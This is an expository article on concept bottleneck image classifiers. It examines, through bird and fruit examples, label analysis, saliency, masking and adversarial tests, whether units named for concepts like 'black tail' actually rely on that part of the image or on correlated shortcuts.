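# Whether concept units in image classifiers detect the named concept or a correlated shortcut

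## Concept units and what their names claim

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that scores a picture on a list of named attributes, or concepts, and then predicts the picture's class from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird with a clearly visible black tail, a CBM trained on birds returns a species and a high score from an output named "tail colour". The score may mean that the model detected the black tail and counted it towards the species, as most people would assume. But the output may instead respond to the bird's black head or the forest behind it, in which case the score would be the same if the tail were white or not in the picture.

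Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though classifiers built on named attributes are older. They wanted people to be able to check and correct the concepts behind a prediction. A radiologist who doubts a model's grade for an arthritic knee can check whether the model scored a bone spur as present, correct that score, and see whether the grade changes. An ordinary network doesn't allow this. Such checks and corrections are useful only if the bone-spur score is based on bone spurs.

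### From image to class

The first part of a CBM, the concept predictor *g*, maps an image *x* to a list of concept scores, ĉ = *g*(*x*). Each score is the output of one concept unit and carries one concept's name. The second part, the label predictor *f*, maps the scores to a class, *f*(ĉ), and receives nothing else from the image. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, *g* is a deep image-recognition network and *f* is a single linear layer. The score for class *y* is therefore a plain sum:

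$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{y,j}\,\hat{c}_j$$

Here $w_{y,j}$ is the weight of concept *j* for class *y*, and $b_y$ is a constant. Suppose the tail unit gives the bird a raw score of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9, and its weight for some species is 1.5. A person can then calculate that the tail adds 3.3 to that species' total. A "hooked bill" unit with a score of −1.4 and a weight of 0.5 subtracts 0.7. The classifier predicts the species with the highest total.

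This breakdown is exact, unlike most explanations of neural networks, but it covers only the step from scores to class. It doesn't show how *g* computed 2.2 from the pixels, and the reader's only information about that step is the unit's name.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. An independent CBM trains *g* on images with concept labels and *f* on the true concept labels, so *f*'s training doesn't include *g*'s mistakes. A sequential CBM trains *g* first, then trains *f* on *g*'s scores. A joint CBM trains both parts at once on the class error plus a weighted concept error, so the class error also affects the concept scores. On birds, the joint version misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.0% for the independent version and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

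### The bird photographs

Those figures come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), the standard test bed for this kind of model. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker, not a bird expert, marked 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The dataset also records where the main body parts are, so researchers can cover a tail or check whether a unit responds to it.

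The crowdworkers often disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were marked as having black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. They then kept the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, point out that "wing colour" is not a single unit but a set of units, one for each colour. The unit in the example is therefore, strictly, "tail colour: black".

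The vote removes noise, but it also makes each label describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A black-tailed species keeps its "black tail" label even in a photograph where a branch hides the tail. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-level labels agree with the original per-image labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

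### Where a unit gets its name

In the original design, people label the concepts in each training image, and training pushes each unit's output towards the labels for one concept, which give the unit its name. A unit is called the tail unit because its scores match the tail labels, whichever image features produce the match.

Few datasets come with such labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead used a network that was already trained and left it frozen. For each concept, they ran 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, through the network and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups of internal feature vectors. The direction *v* perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. A new image with features *h*(*x*) gets the score ⟨*h*(*x*), *v*⟩/‖*v*‖², which measures how far its features extend along *v*. A sparse linear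 layer then turns the scores into classes, completing the post-hoc CBM. The concept images can come from a different collection than the task's images, as they did in all the paper's experiments except the one on CUB. Naming the score after the concept then also assumes that whatever separated the two groups in one collection still marks the concept in the other. The direction can be misleading even within one collection. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that directions found by linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

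Text can replace the concept images. CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well a picture matches a phrase, so it can score every photograph for "a black tail" without anyone labelling one. In the label-free CBM of Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2023), training makes each unit's activations rise and fall with CLIP's scores for its phrase across the training images. They built their CUB model, which has 211 such units, without CUB's attribute names or annotations. The name "black tail" on one of these units means roughly that its activation is high when CLIP gives the picture a high score for those words, and CLIP computes that score from the whole picture.

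None of these procedures restricts which part of the image a unit may use. The example images are whole photographs, and the labels and CLIP scores apply to each photograph as a whole.

### What a reader may take from the name

Naming a concept unit "black tail" can imply claims of different strength. The weakest is agreement, which means that on images like those in the training set, the unit's score is high when the tail is black and low when it is not. Grounding is a stronger claim, that the score depends on the appearance of the tail itself, the evidence a person would point to. Robustness means that the score still follows the tail's colour when a black tail appears without the things that usually accompany it, or when those things appear without a black tail.

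There is good evidence that concept units agree with their labels. The CUB units of Koh and colleagues disagreed with the species-level labels only 3.1% to 3.4% of the time. This low error rate somewhat overstates how well the units work, because on average only about one label in ten is positive, so a unit that always output "absent" would be right about nine times out of ten. But the average F1 score, which gives no credit for correct absences, was 0.92, so the units had clearly learned to tell positives from negatives. Koh and colleagues caution in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

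Suppose that nearly every black-headed species in the training photographs also has a black tail. A "black tail" unit that responds to black heads will then match its label on nearly every training and test image. Covering the tail with a grey patch won't change the unit's score, so grounding fails. Pasting a white tail onto the same bird will leave the score high, so robustness fails too. Concept accuracy on the usual test photographs doesn't reveal either failure, because those photographs contain the same pairing of heads and tails. Saralajew and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model that recognises the species and looks up its attributes in a table would score 100% on CUB's species-level concept labels without examining a single attribute.

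Koh and colleagues partly tested robustness by cutting the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. They paired each species with one kind of scene in training and reshuffled the pairings at test time. Concept error was about 7%, roughly double the figure on ordinary CUB, though the two figures are only loosely comparable because the models were trained on different images. The species error was 48% for the joint CBM and 63% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues plausibly attribute this real advantage to the fact that many species share a concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training. However, the experiment broke only the link with the background. Every bird kept its own head, so the change would not have hurt the accuracy of a tail unit that responds to heads.

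An ungrounded unit may be good enough for labelling birds if the same heads and tails always occur together in practice. It still gives a false explanation, and Saralajew and colleagues argue that it also undermines correction by hand. During training, *f* learned to treat the tail score as evidence about the species as a whole. A person who looks at the tail and overwrites the score therefore supplies a value with a different meaning from the one *f* learned. They did not test interventions directly.

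The literature calls a good concept unit "faithful", but the word does not specify which claim a paper is making about the unit. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls a concept layer faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts over the images of the task. This definition measures agreement with the correct labels on those images, so a unit meant to detect tails could satisfy it by responding to heads, wherever heads predict tails perfectly. Class accuracy is even weaker evidence, because the same paper confirms that layers of random, meaningless directions can reach competitive accuracy.

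### Shortcuts, failures of locality and leakage

A shortcut is evidence that correlates with a concept in the training data but is not the concept itself. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A unit may then use the blue as evidence for wings, even though it learned from correct concept labels. A shortcut can also lie inside the named part. If a black-tailed species were photographed mostly in deep shade, a "black tail" unit could rely on how dark the tail's pixels are, and it would then also respond to a brown tail in shadow.

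*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region in an image as a minimal set of input features, here pixels, that suffices to determine the concept. A unit respects locality if its score depends only on that region. If judging a concept takes the whole image, the region is the whole image and every unit for that concept passes. When Raman and colleagues blacked out the tail of a CUB bird, the prediction for "Tail Colour" did not change, which they attributed to the model inferring the tail's colour from the body or head. Locality can also fail without a shortcut. They built images of squares and triangles in which the shape at one position gives no information about the shape at another, and changes outside a unit's region still altered its score.

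Raman and colleagues argue that a concept score should indicate whether the concept is present, and that a score assembled from correlations can no longer serve as a separate reason for the class. This is their answer to the objection one might raise that inferring a concept from the rest of the bird is sensible, since a birder who sees only the front half of a crow knows what colour its tail is. The birder's inference also depends on identifying the species, which the tail score is meant to help explain.

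Leakage concerns the information in a concept's score, regardless of which part of the image it came from. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a concept's score carries more information about the class than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, where it carries extra information about other concepts. Formally, task leakage means *I*(Ĉ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), where *I* is mutual information, Ĉ the score, *C* the true concept and *Y* the class. A tail unit could depend only on the tail and still leak, for example by giving 0.91 to one black-tailed species and 0.97 to another. A person would read both values as "black", but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart.

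Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee x-rays. They cut the bottleneck down to a single concept, so that the grade had to be predicted from one number. For one of the ten concepts, the joint CBM predicted the grade with a root mean square error of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, whereas a model given the concept's true value had an error of 0.80. The joint CBM's score must have contained information about the grade that the concept does not. A finer measurement of the same concept might explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it, because the sequential CBM had an error of 0.75 even though its scores are just as fine-grained. Its concept predictor was never trained on the grade. Joint training is not the only source of leakage, however. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that graded scores leak even when the concepts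 are irrelevant to the task.

Some evidence from CUB suggests that leakage is limited. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five joint CBMs separately, with full concept labels, and connected the concept predictor of one to the label predictor of another. Species accuracy fell by only 0.49 percentage points on average, so the concept scores cannot depend much on a code specific to one model. The swap does not show whether the concept predictors detect the named concepts, because all five learned from the same species-level labels and may all respond to the bird's head instead.

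## How correlated labels let a unit learn the wrong evidence

Training changes a concept unit only in response to its errors on labelled photographs. If black heads and black tails always occur together in those photographs, a unit that responds to tails can fit the labels as well as one that responds to heads, however many photographs there are.

### Two units with the same training error

Raman and colleagues give the example of a dataset that contains cherries but no strawberries. All its red fruit is circular, so a model cannot separate "red fruit" from "circular fruit". Suppose the training set has 50 photographs of cherries and 50 of bananas, correctly labelled for "red fruit". Unit A responds to colour and unit B to a circular outline. Each outputs 0.95 when its feature is present and 0.05 when it is absent.

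| Fruit | Training photographs | Label for "red fruit" | Unit A (colour) | Unit B (outline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 50 | present | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Banana | 50 | absent | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Strawberry | 0 | present | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Blueberry | 0 | absent | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The usual training loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p* for each photograph, where *p* is the probability the unit gave to the correct answer. Both units give the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on all 100 photographs, so both have an average loss of 0.051. They would still have equal losses with ten thousand more photographs of cherries and bananas, or on a test set of those two fruits, although they disagree completely about strawberries and blueberries.

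A real unit may also mix the two features. Suppose its raw score is *a* × redness + *b* × roundness, plus a constant, and both features equal 1 for every cherry and 0 for every banana. Every cherry then scores *a* + *b* more than every banana. Training can determine this sum, but the labels contain no information about how it divides between colour and shape. That depends on other things, such as the network's design, its starting weights and which feature is easier to extract from pixels.

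The two units' losses differ only on photographs that show one feature without the other. With ten strawberries in the training set, unit A's average loss stays at 0.051 while unit B's rises to 0.32, and training will push strongly towards colour. A single strawberry among 1,000 cherries and bananas raises unit B's loss only to 0.054. If that strawberry were mislabelled, unit B would have the lower loss.

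### Labels that describe the species

CUB contains many combinations of colours and shapes, but its standard labels omit much of the variation that could separate a concept from those correlated with it. Koh and colleagues introduced a majority vote that gives every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels. The label for concept *j* therefore depends only on the species *y*, $c_j = m_j(y)$. The 11,788 photographs have at most 200 different sets of labels, and another hundred photographs of crows would add no new combination of head and tail labels.

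A tail unit that relies on heads will still make some errors on species whose head and tail differ in colour, but a unit that recognises species will make none, because the species determines the label in every photograph. This is like the fruit example if the dataset had no strawberries.

The vote can even put a grounded unit at a disadvantage. When a branch hides a black tail that the label still lists as present, a unit that depends only on the tail has no evidence for it. If that unit outputs 0.5, its loss is 0.69. A unit that infers the tail from the head can output 0.95, for a loss of 0.05, so training on such photographs favours it.

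Koh and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that shared labels are an approximation, which they consider mostly true for CUB except where something hides a part or where plumage differs by sex or age. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports a user study with two species of sparrow that used only photographs clearly showing every relevant body region, because the labels would otherwise have listed concepts that participants couldn't see.

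Saralajew and colleagues found that species-level and per-image labels agreed 82% of the time. Agreement rose only to about 84% when they kept just the annotations that crowdworkers marked as definite, so hesitant annotators explain little of the mismatch. The overall figure also includes many easy agreements about absent concepts. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) examined 17 attributes, using only photographs whose species-level label was "present", and found that the per-image label agreed in 57.5% of cases.

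Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can reach concept accuracy well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. This is a little too strong, because each per-image label comes from one crowdworker, and a unit that detects tail colours more reliably than a crowdworker would agree with the majority vote more often. But better detection doesn't help when the tail is out of sight, and CBMs reach about 95% to 97% on the species-level labels.

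A more direct test is to change the labels but not the model. Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM that computes each concept score from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so the highest-scoring patch shows exactly where the score came from. They trained it once with species-level labels and once with per-image labels, then compared that patch's position with the recorded positions of the bird's parts. With species-level labels, the patch lay near the correct part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. Their explanation is that the head identifies the species best, so it becomes a stand-in for all the species' attributes. Since only the labels differed, the comparison is good evidence that the majority vote itself encourages the shortcut.

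It also shows that much of the problem remains without the vote. Even with per-image labels, the patch lay near the tail in only 8% of cases for tail concepts and near the leg in 4% for leg concepts. Small parts are hard to find in any case, and the per-image labels also contain errors. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the crowdworker also marked body and tail attributes. Training on such labels rewards a model for predicting the tail from the head.

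Bader and colleagues tested what happens when an attribute departs from its species. They used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. They discarded pictures in which the change had failed, and people who checked a sample judged 98.9% of the attributes correct. On ordinary CUB photographs, concept accuracy was about 97% for the independent and joint CBMs trained on species-level labels, and 85% to 86% for those trained on per-image labels. On the altered birds they behaved as follows:

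| Model and training labels | Detected the new attribute | Still reported the old attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species-level | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint CBM, species-level | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Independent CBM, per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |

For the blue jay, the CBM returned exactly the concepts that the training labels assign to that species. Bader and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the models infer concepts from the species. The models still reported the old attribute in nearly half of the pictures, which supports this interpretation, but a model that relied only on the species would have reported it almost every time and hardly ever detected the new one. The units seem to rely partly on the species and partly on the attribute itself. Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in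 ways that disturb a unit whatever evidence it uses.

Per-image labels reduced both false reports of the old attribute and correct detections of the new one. The units had mostly become more likely to output "absent". Removing the vote does not add birds with new combinations of attributes, so every blue jay in the training images still has a blue crown.

### Predicting a concept from its companions

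A shortcut doesn't have to match the concept perfectly to achieve a low error. Raman and colleagues try to state how low in a theorem. Suppose a model already predicts some of its concepts without error, and concept *j* is not one of them. The model can use the known concepts as clues. A clue has the form "if known concept *i* has the value *r*, predict the value *q* for concept *j*", where 1 means present and 0 means absent. "If the head is black, predict a black tail" is a clue with *r* = 1 and *q* = 1. The theorem uses three quantities:

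- *s* is the number of different clues.
- α limits how often a clue is wrong when it applies: $P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \ge 1-\alpha$ for every clue.
- β is a minimum for how often each clue applies: $P(c_i = r) \ge \beta$.

According to the theorem, there is then a predictor that uses only the known concepts and whose error satisfies

$$P(\hat{c}_j \ne c_j) \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The predictor in the proof goes through the clues in order, follows the first one that applies, and outputs "absent" if none does. The term α covers the cases where the clue it follows is wrong, and $(1-\beta)^s$ covers the images to which no clue applies. With four clues, each wrong at most 5% of the time and each applying to at least half of the images, α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and *s* = 4, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁴ = 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125. A "black tail" unit could then be right on almost 89% of images without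 using any pixels of the tail.

The proof, however, multiplies the separate probabilities to get the probability that no clue applies, which relies on an assumption the theorem doesn't state, that the known concepts are independent. Suppose the four known concepts are identical, such as four names for a black head, and half of the birds have one. All four clues then apply to the same half of the images, so the chance that none applies is 0.5, not 0.0625. Let the tail be black in 95% of the black-headed birds and in 50% of the others. Every condition of the theorem holds, yet the best possible predictor errs on 5% of the black-headed birds and 50% of the others, for a total error of 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275. This exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.1125, so the theorem as stated is false.

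Even if the known concepts are independent, the proof fails, because it also assumes that a clue is just as reliable when the earlier clues do not apply. Suppose four independent concepts are each present in half of the images. Exactly one is then present in a quarter of the images, and none in a sixteenth. Suppose also that the tail is not black in 40% of the images with exactly one concept, is always black in those with two or more, and is black in half of those with none. Each clue alone is still right 95% of the time, but the smallest achievable error is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.0625 × 0.5, or about 0.131, which again exceeds the bound.

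A simpler version needs neither assumption. Suppose that 95% of black-headed birds have black tails and 95% of the other birds don't. A black-tail unit that detects black heads instead is then wrong on at most 5% of images, because every bird belongs to one of these two groups. Ten more concepts that repeat the head's colour would not improve its accuracy. The shortcut's accuracy depends on whether the correlated concepts together predict the label reliably on nearly all images. When CUB's concepts are labelled by species, the species predicts every label without error.

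Either version shows only that an accurate shortcut exists. Whether training arrives at it is a separate matter, on which experiments have to decide.

### Varying the combinations seen in training

If a unit goes wrong because two features always occur together, training images that separate them should help. Raman and colleagues tested this with a measure they call locality intervention. Two of their other measures alter the pixels of an image, by masking a part or by an adversarial search. Locality intervention compares unaltered images with each other. For an image $x^{(i)}$ and a model with *k* concepts, it is

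$$h_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x^{(l)}:\ c_j^{(l)} = c_j^{(i)}} \left| g(x^{(l)})_j - g(x^{(i)})_j \right|.$$

For each concept *j*, the measure finds a second image $x^{(l)}$ in the dataset with the same true value of the concept but the most different score, then averages these gaps over the concepts. If a "red fruit" unit gives a cherry 0.95 and a strawberry 0.30, the gap is 0.65, although both are red. A value of zero means that images with the same true value of a concept always get the same score for it.

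Raman and colleagues varied the number of concept combinations in the training data. They used CUB, ten kinds of object from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and their own artificial images of eight shapes, each a square or a triangle. A combination is a complete list of concept values, such as which of the eight shapes are squares and which are triangles. They selected between 25% and 100% of the combinations in the original training set and kept only the images with those combinations.

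The measure fell on all three datasets as the share of combinations rose. At 50%, it was 0.06 on the artificial images and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO. A unit's score thus became more consistent when its concept appeared in more varied combinations during training, as expected from the fruit example.

Two features of the experiment make consistency weaker evidence of grounding. First, dropping combinations also drops their images, so the models trained on fewer combinations had less data of every kind, and on CUB with species-level labels they lost whole species. Second, the measure requires only that the two images have the same concept value, not that the tail's pixels are the same, so a unit that depends only on the tail can score badly because one tail is sharp and the other blurred. The measure can expose a shortcut that fails on some evaluation images, but a unit that depends on heads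 can still score perfectly if heads and tails match in every image of the evaluation set.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* by examining which input features their models used. When the concept labels were accurate and the concepts appeared in many different combinations, units learned to rely on the features a person would expect. Per-image labels were not strictly necessary for this, but they made it far easier, and Furby and colleagues recommend them. This fits the results on altered birds, where per-image labels without new combinations were not enough.

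The best evidence that CBMs can resist a shortcut is the experiment in which Koh and colleagues pasted CUB birds onto new backgrounds, a dataset they call TravelingBirds. All of the models suffered from the change of scene, but the CBMs suffered less:

| Model | Species error on CUB | Species error on TravelingBirds | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 |
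| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 |

The ordinary network had the lowest error on the original photographs and the highest on the altered ones. The increases in error are only a rough measure, since the two columns come from separately trained models. Still, the ordinary network's error on the altered photographs was 13 to 14 points higher than the CBMs', a difference far larger than the variation between training runs.

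Koh and colleagues explain the gap by noting that species share concepts. If all the robins in training appear against the sky, a network that predicts species directly can learn "sky means robin" and be right every time. But each of the 112 concepts belongs to at least ten species, so a concept unit for black wings is trained on black-winged birds against at least ten kinds of scene. If there are ten such species with equally many photographs, the sky is behind only a tenth of the black-winged birds, whereas black wings appear in most photographs of all ten species.

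Sharing makes the shortcut harder to learn, but it doesn't remove it. Each scene belongs to one species in training, and the species fixes the concept labels, so the ten scenes together predict "black wings" perfectly. A network with enough capacity could learn the list of scenes. The wing and the background are as perfectly correlated as red and round, and the CBM's advantage comes from the wing rule being simpler than the list. The species errors near 50% suggest that the units learned some of the background anyway, though unfamiliar scenes can also confuse a unit that never used the training scenes as evidence.

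Sharing a concept among species also protects its unit only from features that vary among those species. If the ten species with black tails all have black heads, training won't discourage a tail unit from relying on the head. Koh and colleagues call the experiment a toy one and say they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

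## Which image regions drive a concept unit

A tail unit can rely on the head when the labels for the two are correlated, but it takes tests on the trained model to show whether a particular unit does. Researchers have mapped the pixels that most affect a unit's score, altered parts of the image to see whether the score changes, and compared a unit's most active area with the recorded position of the body part. On CUB, the results mostly suggest that units rely on regions outside the named part, although each kind of test can wrongly pass or fail a unit.

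### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives every pixel a number for its influence on one output of a network, here a concept score. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x*′, such as pure noise, and adds up the gradients along the straight path between them. For pixel *i* and concept *j*, the result is

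$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Over all pixels, these values sum to the difference between the unit's score for the image and its score for the baseline.

Margeloiu and colleagues applied these methods to joint and independent CBMs trained on CUB. For "wing pattern", they averaged the maps for the solid, spotted and striped units. The averaged maps covered the whole bird instead of the wing. For "leg colour", the maps missed the leg with every method. Both models had predicted the concepts in these images correctly, so prediction errors don't explain the maps. Joint training doesn't explain them either, because the independent CBM's maps had the same faults.

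*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar results using a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a concept's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Concepts describing different parts of a bird did not map to distinct regions of the image, and concepts with similar scores tended to have similar maps.

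Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may be ill-equipped to study concept bottlenecks. A small example shows one way this can happen. Let *h* = 1 if the head is black and *t* = 1 if the tail is black, and suppose a unit's score is 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*), which equals 1 if either part is black. For a bird with both, the gradient is zero for the head and for the tail, because a slight change to one doesn't affect the score while the other is black. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline where both are 0, assigns 0.5 to each. For the same unit, then, the gradient map leaves out the tail while the Integrated Gradients map includes it.

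Heatmaps can still sometimes show that a concept unit depends on the right part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) used Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from one of the network's late layers, to compare a model designed to localise its concepts with earlier label-free concept bottleneck models. It reports that most maps for the earlier models highlighted irrelevant regions or several parts at once, while those for the new model fell on the named part. Because Grad-CAM could produce well-placed maps for the new model, the method is less likely to explain every bad map, though this evidence comes from example images rather than a count.

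Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, did count. They cropped each CUB photograph to the bird, made a heatmap for each concept present, and placed a box of 90 by 90 pixels around the map's highest point. A concept passes on an image if its true region lies inside the box. The score is the pass rate for each concept, averaged over all the concepts that belong to a body part. For the existing kinds of CBM, Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that gave the best scores of the heatmap methods they tried. They built each kind on five convolutional networks and three vision transformers:

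| Model | Score on convolutional networks | Score on vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard CBM (passes on only yes-or-no concept values) | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free CBM | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |

If the images were 224 pixels square, a common input size for these networks, the box would cover about 16% of the picture, and the transformers would score no better than a box placed at random. Their low scores may be due to poor maps rather than worse units, since Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks.

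Even in convolutional networks, the position of a peak is uncertain evidence of which image region drives a concept unit. Huang and colleagues point out that a cell in the last feature map does not necessarily represent the corresponding place in the photograph. Each cell can contain information from a wide area, so a peak over the belly may still reflect the colour of the head.

In one example from Huang and colleagues, a standard CBM gave a bird a probability of 86.4% for "forehead: gray", and Grad-CAM put the evidence on the underside of the body. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%, a result that doesn't depend on the heatmap being right.

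### Adversarial changes outside the region

Raman and colleagues turned such changes into measurements. Their locality leakage metric measures how far an adversary can move a unit's score without touching the concept's local region. Despite its name, it doesn't measure leakage in the sense of extra information in the score. For an image *x* and *k* concepts,

$$h_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'} \left| g(x')_j - g(x)_j \right|,$$

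where *x*′ may be any image that has the same pixels as *x* in the local region of concept *j*. If someone can lower a "black tail" score from 0.95 to 0.15 by changing only pixels outside the tail, that concept contributes 0.80. Raman and colleagues searched for the worst *x*′ with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that moves the score most and restores the protected ones.

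The experiment used artificial images of squares and triangles, with one, two, four or eight shapes per image. Each position has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle", and evidence at another position does not help a unit predict its concept. The concept predictors were convolutional networks with three to seven layers. After 50 passes through the training data, all classified every concept and every image correctly.

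Locality leakage was nevertheless at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for the seven-layer ones, whatever the number of shapes. To check whether depth was the cause, Raman and colleagues held the number of parameters constant in one set of networks and the area covered by the convolutions constant in another. Leakage in the seven-layer networks still reached 1.0. In simpler, fully connected networks, however, deeper models generally leaked less than shallow ones. Leakage in the single-layer models rose with width, from 0.63 to 0.97, but varied a lot between runs.

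These results show that a unit with perfect accuracy and no incentive to use outside evidence can still be affected by changes outside its region. They don't show that the unit relies on outside evidence in ordinary pictures. For example, a "square" unit might have a raw score of +3 for a square and −3 for a triangle, plus 0.01 times the departure of each of 1,000 background pixels from its usual brightness. On ordinary images, where the background hardly varies, the shape decides the score. But an adversary who darkens all 1,000 pixels by 0.6 in an image of a square lowers the raw score from +3 to −3 and the probability of "square" from 0.95 to 0.05, for a locality leakage of 0.90. The unit has no shortcut, but the effects of its many tiny weights add up when all the background pixels change in the same direction.

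Many kinds of neural networks are open to such attacks, so adversarial fragility alone is weak evidence about what a concept name means. Raman and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They treat locality and spurious correlations as separate problems, and they repeated the search with a penalty for moving far from the original image. A stronger penalty lowered the leakage, but they still found slightly altered images with leakage near 1. This result counters the objection that the altered images were too strange to matter, but it doesn't distinguish a fragile unit from one with a shortcut, because tiny changes that flip an output are typical of adversarial examples.

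Adversarial training, a common remedy for this fragility, helped only a little. In the two-shape images, leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem either, because no stopping point gave both perfect accuracy and low leakage.

Locality leakage also measures something different from the information in a concept's score. Raman and colleagues computed two existing impurity scores, which test how well the scores for one concept, or a set of concepts, predict another concept. Both showed little impurity at every depth, while locality leakage varied widely. Similarly, in the example with 1,000 background pixels, the "square" score would carry no information about another shape in any ordinary picture.

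### Covering one part at a time

Masking is a milder test. Raman and colleagues covered the local region of a concept with black and recorded how far the concept's own score moved, then covered the region of an unrelated concept and recorded the movement again. Let *M*(*x*, *j*) be the image with the region of concept *j* covered, and let *S_j* be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of *j*. The two metrics are

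$$h_{rm} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left| g(M(x,j))_j - g(x)_j \right|$$

for relevant masking and

$$h_{im} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{j' \in S_j}\left| g(M(x,j'))_j - g(x)_j \right|$$

for irrelevant masking. A unit that depends on the tail should have a high first value and a second value close to zero.

CUB records only a centre point for each body part, so the mask blacked out all pixels within a distance of 30% of the image's width from that point, except those closer to another part's centre. COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, has a box around each object, and the mask filled the box. Besides the standard and label-free CBMs, Raman and colleagues tested concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number, and probabilistic CBMs, which also represent how uncertain that vector is.

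| Data | Model | Change from relevant masking | Change from irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, masking the named part had almost the same effect as masking another part. In a breakdown by part, masking the belly changed the scores of belly concepts about as much as those of back and forehead concepts.

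The relevant value of 0.113 is not low for this dataset, because most concepts are absent from any one bird and a score already near zero should barely change when a mask hides the part. Suppose the units are perfectly grounded and their scores are near zero when there is no evidence for the concept. If one concept in ten is present and each of these scores falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the average change is 0.09. If one in five is present, it is 0.18, so the observed value lies within that range. Raman and colleagues describe a change of 15% as a loss in accuracy, but the metric measures change in the score, which can occur without the prediction switching between "present" and "absent". The irrelevant value is stronger evidence against the CUB units, because it should be close to zero and is 0.107.

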